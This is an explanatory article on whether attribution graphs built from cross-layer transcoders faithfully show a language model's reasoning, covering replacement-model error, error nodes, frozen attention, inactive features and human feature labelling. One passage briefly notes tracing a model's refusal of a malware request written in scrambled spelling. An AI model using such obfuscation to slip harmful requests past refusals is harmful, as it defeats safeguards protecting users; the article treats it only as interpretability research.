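# Do attribution graphs show real reasoning chains? Replacement-model error and human feature labels

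## How a model's computation becomes a labelled diagram

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model took to turn a specific prompt into a specific output. Its nodes represent pieces of the input, internal units that researchers have given names such as "Texas", and candidate outputs. Its arrows represent the influence of one node on another. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the current version in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's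 lightweight production model.

The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and the published diagram has a box for each step. It is harder to tell whether Haiku takes similar steps, because it takes several operations to turn the model's computation into the diagram. Some of these operations are learned in training, some follow a formula, and the rest depend on human judgement.

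### The model and its neurons

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads move information between token positions, which is how something about "Dallas" can reach the word "is", where the model has to produce its answer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and sends the vector through a large bank of neurons. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as

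$$x_{mid} = x_{pre} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{next} = x_{mid} + \text{MLP}(x_{mid})$$

where *h* runs over the attention heads. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Since each part only ever adds to it, the stream at any point equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier parts. The arrows of an attribution graph depend on this fact: when a later unit takes its input from the stream, one can split that input into the shares that came from each earlier contributor.

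A drawback of using neurons as the units of such a diagram is that most are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Some researchers think the case against neurons is overstated, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from neurons directly. The Dallas diagram uses learned units instead.

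Those units come from a transcoder, a second network that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer. It takes the same input as the MLP and tries to produce the same output, but it has far more units and only a few of them are active at a time. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues,

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit, or feature, has an encoder vector, which determines what the feature responds to, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activity. In the small model GPT-2, for example, they found a feature whose strongest direct inputs were tokens like "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", and they took it to be a detector of mostly Polish surnames. Nobody had asked for a surname feature. Training produced it, and people recognised it afterwards.

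### The cross-layer transcoder

One can train a separate transcoder for each layer (a per-layer transcoder, or PLT). Both Anthropic papers rely instead on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features take their input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the true output of the MLP there. The feature activations are

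$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

JumpReLU lets a value through if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output adds up contributions from features at this layer and all earlier layers:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A PLT is a CLT with only the $\ell' = \ell$ term. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), a study of image models, therefore treats the PLT as a degenerate case of the CLT.

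Training minimises the sum of two quantities. One is the squared reconstruction error, added up over layers:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2$$

The other is a charge for having features active:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts active features. The formula also includes the length of the feature's decoder vectors, so shrinking an activation and lengthening those vectors to compensate doesn't lower the penalty.

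Training finds the features, but people choose how many there are, the constants λ and *c*, and the training text. The Haiku diagrams come from a CLT with 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues report that they generally aimed for the low hundreds of active features per token, because early trials suggested that this gave interpretable results in their graph viewer. The wish for a readable diagram therefore had some influence on the features themselves.

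Neither loss term measures whether the transcoder reaches the MLP's output by the same intermediate steps as the model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with zero error on its training text might have learned a different function, one whose outputs differ from the model's on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that broad training data and the requirement to match every layer, not just the final answer, reduce this risk, but they offer no guarantee.

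### A copy of the model for one prompt

The replacement model uses the CLT's reconstructions in place of all the MLP layers' outputs and computes attention as usual. Small errors at early layers change the inputs to later layers, so errors compound, and on many prompts the replacement model's top prediction differs from the original model's.

To diagram one prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is closer to the original model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and its normalisation denominators (the numbers it divides by to rescale the stream before each part). They hold both constant in the local replacement model. At every layer and position, they also compute the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction, and add it back as a fixed error term.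 These steps all follow formulas and require no human judgement.

The local replacement model matches the original's internal activations and output exactly because the error terms force it to. The match is therefore not strong evidence that the copy is faithful. A transcoder that reconstructed nothing would match just as well, with every MLP output contained entirely in the error terms. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the error terms are specific to the input, so the local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

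Freezing attention also means that the graph records what information the heads carried but not why they took it from a particular position. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". Their graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the predicted one. Attention probably picked out the earlier "Sally" because it came after "Aunt", but the graph does not show this. Similarly, the Dallas graph cannot show why the last position drew on "Dallas".

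### Arrows

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lists the four kinds of node the graph now has: one per input token, one per active feature at each position, one error node per layer and position, and the output. No arrows lead into token nodes, because the computation starts there. Error nodes have no incoming arrows either, so the graph doesn't show where they come from, even though each stands for something the model computed from the prompt.

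With attention and normalisation held constant, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The arrow from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the activation of the source on this prompt times a "virtual weight" between the two features. In full,

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{enc,t}$$

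The weight of an edge between two features depends on a sum over the layers before the target. At each of these layers, the source adds a vector, which the matrix *J* carries forward along every route through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream. Each term measures how closely the result aligns with the target's encoder vector. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), the source writes to only one layer, so the sum has a single term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes this term as the product of the source's decoder vector, the frozen *J* and the target's encoder vector.

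In a hypothetical example, a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so the arrow between them has weight 4 × 0.5 = 2. If all other arrows into the Texas feature add up to 3 and its threshold is 4, the total of 5 activates it. Without the contribution from Dallas, the total would be 3 and the Texas feature would be inactive.

This arithmetic is exact for the local replacement model, but not necessarily for the original model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that weights between transcoder features are properties of the replacement model, and describe the original only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP. The review adds that no bound on the approximation error carries through to the attributions, so each arrow has a number but no error bar.

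### Names and boxes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A pruning formula ranks nodes and arrows by their estimated influence on the output, and a person chooses the cutoff. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They set them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph a manageable size.

The researchers then labelled the remaining features by looking at the passages of text on which each was most active and the output tokens it most promoted. They sometimes started from automated labels, but generally found human labels more reliable. Features in early layers, which respond to particular words, are fairly easy to name, as are features in late layers, which promote particular output words. The abstract features in between are harder, and Ameisen and colleagues say they may also consult the other features to which these connect.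 This is a sensible way to interpret a graph, but it means that such a label is not independent evidence for the arrows around it. If a feature is named "Texas" partly because "Dallas" feeds it, the path from Dallas to Texas is a little less informative than it looks.

Finally, people group features into supernodes, the boxes in the published diagram. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering methods, but none covered the range of groupings they needed, so they grouped features by hand, based on the aspect of each feature that mattered for the claim they were making. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce this manual work.

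Grouping and labelling the features in the Dallas boxes took considerable judgement. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the "capital" box holds four features that respond most strongly to the exact word, along with more general ones, including one that is active on phrases for "capital" in several languages. The "say a capital" box includes a feature whose strongest direct outputs look unrelated to capitals; they included it because it is often active just before the name of a capital. They put a feature that is active on landmarks in central Texas in the "say Austin" box because the token it promotes most is "Austin". The "Texas" box contains no general Texas feature. Its features respond to various specific Texan matters, one of them to law and government in the state, and Lindsey and colleagues judged that on this prompt they collectively represent the concept of Texas. That may well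 be right, but the label "Texas" describes their interpretation of several features taken together.

### The Dallas diagram and what its authors claim

In the diagram, the "Dallas" features, with some help from features for "state", activate "Texas". In parallel, "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both raise the probability of the output "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin". Another arrow runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

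Lindsey and colleagues conclude from this that the replacement model performs multi-step reasoning. They claim that Haiku itself "performs genuine two-step reasoning internally", and that this coexists with "shortcut" reasoning. To extend their conclusion to Haiku, they rely on interventions, experiments in which they changed the activity of features inside the original model. They also stress that the graph considerably simplifies the true mechanisms, and they present their examples as successes from a method that gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

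In two-step reasoning, the input produces an intermediate result (Texas), and a later step uses that result to produce the answer (Austin). Two weaker processes, association and a shortcut path, can resemble this. In an association, "Dallas" might raise the activity of everything Texan, including Houston, oil and Austin, while "capital" raises the names of capitals in general. Austin then becomes the most active answer because both words raise it, though no step has inferred which state contains Dallas and then used that inference. A shortcut path leads from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, as it might if the model had memorised a similar sentence.

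The diagram separates the shortcut from the rest quite well by giving it its own arrow, but it is much worse at separating a chain of reasoning from an association. Inputs in the local replacement model add up, so "Texas" and "say a capital" appear as two contributions to "Austin". A model that looks up the capital of an inferred state could produce this picture, and so could a model with two overlapping associations. The activity of Texas features does not show which of these is happening either. Barez and colleagues, writing about attempts to read information out of a network's activations, urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. An arrow leading out of the "Texas" box is stronger evidence than mere presence, since it means that the replacement model makes some use of those features, but it does not show what kind of use.

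The diagram can be wrong in two ways, and either can happen without the other. The graph might describe only the replacement model, the network that researchers built to imitate Haiku, or the labels might misdescribe the graph's features. For example, the features might do in Haiku exactly what the arrows indicate, while the ones labelled "Texas" respond to something broader, such as place names in the American South. Or every label might be accurate for a replacement model that takes steps Haiku never takes. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, noting that indirect effects a graph predicts over several steps "may not even exist within the underlying model".

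Approximation error can hide real reasoning chains as well as create false ones. Suppose Haiku does infer Texas, but the CLT has no feature that captures the inference. The contribution then lands in an error node with no inputs and no label, and the graph shows only the direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, so a real chain looks like memorisation. Something close to this happened when Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request for malware in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find where the refusal came from. Lindsey and colleagues met a milder case in their study of rhyming poems, where they found features for a planned rhyme word in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the CLT may have lacked features for the other words, or that Haiku may not always plan ahead, but they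 could not tell which from the graphs alone.

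## Measurements of how much of the model a graph accounts for

Approximation error can hide a real chain of reasoning or help produce a false one, so its size matters. Ameisen and colleagues measured it in three ways. They ran the replacement model without any error terms and compared its predictions with the original model's. They computed how far the CLT's reconstructions were from the true MLP outputs. They also calculated how much of the influence in an attribution graph starts at error nodes. Most of their figures are for 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, not for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Dallas diagram.

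The error terms make the local replacement model match the original exactly, whatever transcoder is used, so this match can't serve as a fourth measurement.

### Running the replacement model without error terms

In the strictest test, Ameisen and colleagues gave 18L and its replacement model the same short text prompts and checked whether both ranked the same next token first. The top tokens matched on about 50% of the prompts with the largest CLT for 18L, which has 10 million features, and less often with smaller CLTs and with PLTs.

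The researchers kept only prompts where 18L predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes tokens that are easy to guess, so the replacement model would probably agree with 18L more often on ordinary text. The correctness requirement may instead raise the measured agreement, because when 18L is wrong, the replacement model has to make the same mistake to agree with it.

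On half of these prompts, the features do not produce the original model's answer by themselves. A graph for one of those prompts needs the error terms and the recorded attention patterns to reach that answer. A mismatch can occur even when most of the replacement model's steps are right, because errors compound and one bad layer can spoil the final answer. The CLT was also trained only on the original model's activations, so it soon receives inputs unlike those in its training. Agreement is only weak evidence that the two models work the same way, because different networks can produce "Austin" by different routes.

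### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction error is a more direct measure, because it compares the CLT with the MLPs layer by layer and does not let errors build up. Researchers usually give it as a share of the variation in the MLP's output. *Cross-Layer TopK* defines this share for layer $\ell$ as

$$\text{FVU}^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^{\ell} - \bar{y}^{\ell}\|^2}$$

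where $\bar{y}^{\ell}$ is the layer's average output and FVU stands for "fraction of variance unexplained". A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always produced the average output would score 1.

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% for their largest 18L CLT and 21.7% for their largest Haiku CLT. The Haiku CLT has three times as many features (30 million against 10 million) and nearly three times as many active per token (235 against 88), but its error is still almost twice as large. The 18L figure therefore does not apply to the Dallas diagram.

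Both figures are averages over layers, which can hide large differences between them. *Cross-Layer TopK* trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 36 layers. When each layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was about 5–12% in the first few layers, rose above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and fell below 4% in the last layer. Letting the CLT move features to the harder layers improved the figures for layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 points. The error may be distributed differently in Haiku. But if a model does infer "Texas" as an intermediate result, we would expect it to do so between the layers that detect "Dallas" and those that select "Austin", and the CLT's error in Qwen is highest in the middle layers.

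The 21.7% is based on squared error, so it reflects the size of what is missing, not its importance to Haiku's reasoning. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* has evidence that a larger error can have less effect on the output. It tested a replacement for the MLPs in Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, that kept only the most active neurons at each MLP and used a trained linear map to adjust their combined output. This replacement left much more variance unexplained than transcoders did, yet its next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's. Other models showed the same pattern. Some of what transcoders reconstruct evidently has little effect on the output, and the same may be true of some of what they miss. But a small missing part could also be decisive, and the percentage can't distinguish these cases.

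### The replacement score and the completeness score

To see how much the errors matter for a particular answer, one has to follow them through the graph. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for this, and *Cross-Layer TopK* gives both as formulas. The first step is to ignore the sign of every arrow and rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}$$

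Here *u* is the node where the arrow starts and *v* the node where it ends. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled arrows along it, and the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them:

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

Every path that leads to the output starts at either an input token or an error node, since no other nodes lack inputs. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at tokens:

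$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{\text{out},\,e}$$

The completeness score looks at one node at a time. Let $f_v$ be the share of node *v*'s input that comes from tokens or features. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output, with the output itself counted at weight 1:

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{\text{out},\,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{\text{out},\,v}}$$

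To illustrate the difference, suppose a graph has two features, A labeled "Dallas" and B labeled "Texas", and the output is "Austin". The rescaled inputs are as follows.

| Node | From the token | From A | From B | From error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("Dallas") | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 |
| B ("Texas") | – | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Output ("Austin") | – | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A influences the output directly (0.3) and through B (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), for a total of 0.6. The token supplies 0.8 of A's input, so the replacement score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The remaining 0.52 comes from error nodes: 0.1 from the output's error node, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 from B's, and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 from A's.

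In the completeness calculation, the output has a share of 0.9 and a weight of 1, B has a share of 0.5 and a weight of 0.6, and A has a share of 0.8 and a weight of 0.6. The weighted average is (0.90 + 0.30 + 0.48) / 2.2, or about 0.76.

A simplified drawing of this graph, without the error nodes, would look complete, with arrows from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. But the full chain from the token through Dallas and Texas to Austin carries only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 of the influence. The shortcut path carries the same amount (0.8 × 0.3), and more than half of the influence comes from nodes that nobody can interpret. Neither score distinguishes the chain from the shortcut. Both scores would change if B disappeared from the CLT and its contribution went into an error node, but a graph without B could score very well if the model really used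 only the shortcut.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a real prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone". The CLT graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The PLT graph has scores of 0.78 and 0.37. The two graphs are almost equal on completeness, but the CLT graph scores much higher on replacement.

Much of this gap could arise because paths tend to be longer in PLT graphs. As a rough calculation, suppose that every node drew the same share of its input from tokens and features rather than from error nodes. With a share of 0.80 and two steps from token to output, the replacement score would be 0.8² = 0.64. With a share of 0.78 and four steps, it would be 0.78⁴ = 0.37. Real graphs are much less regular, but longer chains can give a graph a far lower replacement score even when the error at each node is nearly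 the same. A graph that represents each intermediate step separately will therefore tend to score below one that goes straight to the answer, regardless of which is closer to what the model does.

The scores also don't account for contributions that cancel, so errors can affect more than a tenth of what happens even when the completeness score is 0.9. Suppose a feature receives +5 and −4 from other features and +1 from an error node, and becomes active when its total input exceeds 1.5. The scores add contributions by absolute value, so the error counts as one tenth of the input. But the total is 2 with the error and 1 without it, so the feature would be inactive if the error were missing.

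A high score doesn't show that people can understand the nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that a graph made from all of a model's own neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. Neurons reproduce the MLP exactly, so there is no error, but the graph may be impossible to read. Wrong labels don't affect the scores, since the formulas contain only arrow weights.

A score also depends on which version of the graph is measured. Ameisen and colleagues' comparison uses full graphs, before pruning. When they score pruned graphs, they count the deleted nodes as error, which lowers the result. They chose not to score the simplified diagrams with a few labelled boxes, because these often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses the same two names for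 a different calculation, taken from Neuronpedia, a website for building and sharing attribution graphs. That calculation counts only features that someone has put into a group, so a score of 0.6 from it isn't comparable with the 0.61 for the telephone prompt.

### Scores on open-weight models

Researchers outside Anthropic can now compute these scores for models that anyone can download. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with 20–30% of the variance unexplained. In one example, GPT-2's graph for 'The opposite of "large" is' has a replacement score of 0.77.

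*Cross-Layer TopK* finds lower replacement scores on the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. The researchers trained four CLTs with about 1.2 million features each, using a different rule in each to decide which features are active on a token. JumpReLU, the rule Ameisen and colleagues used, keeps features above a threshold. Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in every layer, and Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest across all 36 layers. Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects features across many tokens at once during training and switches to thresholds afterwards.

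| CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The scores are averages over 100 prompts, without confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may not mean much. All four graphs have completeness scores near 0.9, and about 40% of the influence on the output in each starts at error nodes.

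The CLT with the worst reconstruction also has the second-best replacement score. The researchers attribute this to its 452 active features, which create more routes for influence. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that break a vector into features and rebuild it from them. On 300 held-out conversations, a "nested" design had a slightly worse error per token than an ordinary one (0.167 against 0.162) but scored higher on both replacement and completeness. The paper leaves the reason to future work. Lower reconstruction error therefore does not reliably mean a better graph, even by the graph's own scores.

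It isn't clear why the Qwen figures are lower than those for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Qwen is larger and deeper, so error can enter its paths at more points, but the two teams also used different training text and may have used different prompts. None of these figures can substitute for a score on Haiku's Dallas graph.

### What the error nodes contain

If two-fifths of the influence comes from error nodes, how much the graph explains depends on what those nodes contain. They could contain structured computation for which the CLT has no feature, or just many small residuals with no particular meaning, in which case the labelled features would capture most of the meaningful computation.

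At least some of the error is structured. In the Qwen experiments, doubling the number of features in each layer lowered the unexplained variance on held-out text by about 11%, and doubling the number active per token lowered it by about 9%. A larger CLT can improve on new text only by learning regular patterns, so the smaller one's error nodes must have contained some of those patterns. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. But if the Qwen trend continued beyond the sizes tested, halving the unexplained variance would take about 75 times as many features.

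*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) measured how graph scores change when a model is deliberately edited. The study used MEMIT, which alters weights in several layers so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question, to edit Gemma-2-2B. One edit moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Friedman and Song compared graphs from before and after the edits, using the same CLT, which had been trained on the unedited model. In 20 trials with one edit each, the median replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about the same kind of fact for other subjects, neither score changed appreciably.

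Friedman and Song conclude that the error nodes absorb what the CLT can no longer model. This is plausible, since the damage appears only where the edit changed the answer. The error here is meaningful because it includes the effect of a known change to the weights, the one that makes the model answer "Rome".

The invented graph shows why completeness can fall so little. Suppose an edit cuts the token's share of A's input from 0.8 to 0.2, with error making up the rest. Every path from the token passes through A, so the replacement score drops from 0.48 to 0.12. Completeness drops only from 0.76 to 0.60, because B and the output still get the same shares of their inputs from features. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, one node near the start would count for even less in the average. A graph can therefore have high completeness even when the decisive information entered through an error node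 near the beginning.

Friedman and Song also found that some of the features whose activity changed in the edited graphs were for the history and geography of the old and new answers. If the error nodes were left out of the drawing, a reader could see a sensible group of Rome features and not learn that the information behind them came from a part of the model that the CLT does not describe.

An edited model is an unusual case because the CLT had no chance to learn the new fact, whereas it was trained on Haiku's or Gemma's ordinary behaviour. Friedman and Song also trained the CLT further on the edited model's activations over general text, but the replacement score did not recover, perhaps because general text rarely involves the edited fact. The experiment shows that error nodes can contain a specific fact, but it does not estimate how often they do.

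Preliminary work on sparse autoencoders suggests something similar. Researchers studying how Gemma-2 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects replaced the autoencoders' error terms with average values, and the model's performance on the task collapsed. It recovered when they restored a narrow group of features in the later-middle layers. One hypothesis is that the errors carried unfinished versions of those features, spread over several layers so that no single layer's autoencoder could pick them out. However, attempts to read particular kinds of information directly from the errors were inconclusive. Autoencoder errors also differ from transcoder errors, because an autoencoder reconstructs a vector while a transcoder predicts what an MLP does to it.

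In the Dallas diagram, unexplained input to the "Texas" features could support the two-step chain or weaken it. The input might be further information about Dallas that the CLT failed to capture, in which case the real link from Dallas to Texas is stronger than the arrow shows. Or it might come from something that has little to do with Dallas. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so the graph doesn't show which explanation is right. A low replacement score is therefore a reason to doubt the chain, but not evidence that it is false.

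### Attention patterns

The scores measure only what the MLP reconstructions miss, not what the graph leaves unexplained about attention, because the local replacement model takes its attention patterns from the original model. In the "Aunt Sally" example, an arrow from the earlier "Sally" directly to the output starts at a token and passes through no error node, so it counts fully towards the replacement score. The graph could score close to 1 without showing why the model attended to "Sally".

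A multiple-choice question shows how much this can leave out. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Haiku answered B. In the graph, the answer comes mainly from a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", along with a direct path from the letter "B" and features that promote saying "B". This explains how the letter got from the question to the answer. The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, which is the part one would want to know about.

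The researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They hypothesize that the features help the final position attend to the right option, but they say that this involves significant conjecture. They also mention another possible mechanism, in which the model tags each letter and its answer with a shared marker. They report many cases in which frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless".

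Two selection effects hide such cases. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not the crux of the computation. The prompts used for scoring also leave out some obvious examples. *Cross-Layer TopK*, which follows Ameisen and colleagues' filtering, keeps a prompt only if the correct next token does not already appear in it. That rule excludes "Aunt Sally", where the answer is a repeated name, and would exclude the multiple-choice question, since "B" is among the options. The published averages therefore come from prompts that the model can't answer simply by copying a token from the prompt.

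Attention is difficult to add to the graph. How strongly one position draws on another depends on a product of two vectors, a "query" from the receiving position and a "key" from the supplying one. An explanation therefore has to refer to pairs of features, one for the query and one for the key, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. The attention pattern may also be spread over several heads, so no single head makes sense by itself.

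The research group OpenMOSS has since built what it calls Complete Replacement Models, which add learned, sparse attention units to the transcoders. Neuronpedia offers graphs built with this method for Qwen3-1.7B and has published a version of the Dallas–Austin graph that includes the attention units. For a selected unit, the site lists the features that contribute most to its attention pattern, singly and in pairs. This offers an explanation, missing from Anthropic's diagram, of why the last position draws on "Dallas". However, the explanation applies to a different model, and the attention units are a learned approximation, so they add another source of error.

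### Inactive features

An attribution graph can also leave out features whose inactivity matters. It includes only the features that are active on the prompt, since it would otherwise have millions of nodes. But a model may give an answer partly because something suppressed another response.

Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Haiku, which promote replies saying that it can't answer. Features for familiar people and things suppress them. Haiku can say which sport Michael Jordan plays partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. By default, a graph for that prompt has no nodes for these features, and their absence doesn't affect the replacement or completeness score because inactive features contribute nothing to the sums.

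The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This can reveal features that are inactive on the Jordan prompt but active on the Batkin one. It works if a researcher already suspects what might be suppressed and can write a prompt that releases it. The researcher can then add the missing features to the graph by hand, but this loses some of the method's main advantage, its ability to reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to look for. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a search for inactive features that a single deletion would switch on, which would be more systematic, but they do not report trying it.

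The same gap could affect the Dallas prompt. Haiku might choose Austin over Houston partly because features related to "capital" suppress features that promote large cities. A graph for the output "Austin" would omit the suppressed features, so "capital" would look less important than it is, or seem to matter in a different way than it does. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the usual graph can't rule it out.

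### The prompts behind the published diagrams

Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Unlike the scores, this figure reflects the researchers' own judgement of whether they had learned something. A failure might have any of the causes above, or the graph might have been too tangled to follow. The figure therefore does not measure how many of the graphs were correct.

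Choosing examples partly for their clarity affects how much confidence a clear diagram deserves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approximation error and generous labelling produce an appealing but false chain on 5 prompts in 100. If researchers find 25 of the 100 graphs satisfying, including the 5 false ones, then one in five of the graphs they are likely to publish is false. That is four times the rate among all prompts, before any checks by intervention, which may catch some of the false chains. Because the Dallas example was chosen partly for its clarity, that clarity isn't independent evidence that the diagram is correct.

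The scores could help here, because researchers can compute them for every prompt, including those whose graphs they could not interpret. Ameisen and colleagues already use them to flag prompts on which the method does poorly. Their quantitative comparisons also use 260 randomly sampled passages, though only ones whose next word the model predicted correctly. Averages over these passages represent the method more fairly than the case studies do, but they measure coverage, not how often a graph with good coverage has the right steps. That is hard to determine when nobody knows the model's true mechanism.

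## Toy models in which the true mechanism is known

Researchers can learn the steps a network takes if it is so simple that they can set or read every weight. They then train a transcoder on the network, confirm that the reconstruction error is low, and compare the transcoder's features with the network's known steps. They can't check a graph of a real language model this way, because nobody has an independent account of that model's steps.

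There is some reason to expect a transcoder to use the same mechanism as the model it imitates. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, explains why with an analogy to sorting. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, but two programs with the same memory contents after every step are probably running the same algorithm. Similarly, a transcoder has to match the model after every layer, which leaves it much less room to differ than if it had to match only the final answer. Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, then gives an example in which the mechanisms differ anyway. He asks readers to treat the note like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting and to hold all its claims with low confidence.

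### A feature for something the network never memorised

Olah's network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each neuron takes input from only one entry in the list. Olah first trained a transcoder on random lists in which each entry was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned the two neurons per entry almost exactly.

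He then made 5% of the training examples identical. The repeated list, *p*, had 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The network stayed the same and still handled each entry separately, but the transcoder now learned an extra unit, which Olah calls a datapoint feature:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The product $p \cdot x$ is the sum of the first three entries of $x$. When that sum is high enough, the feature activates and raises all three outputs together. The transcoder's features for the three separate entries had also shifted so that they no longer activated on *p*.

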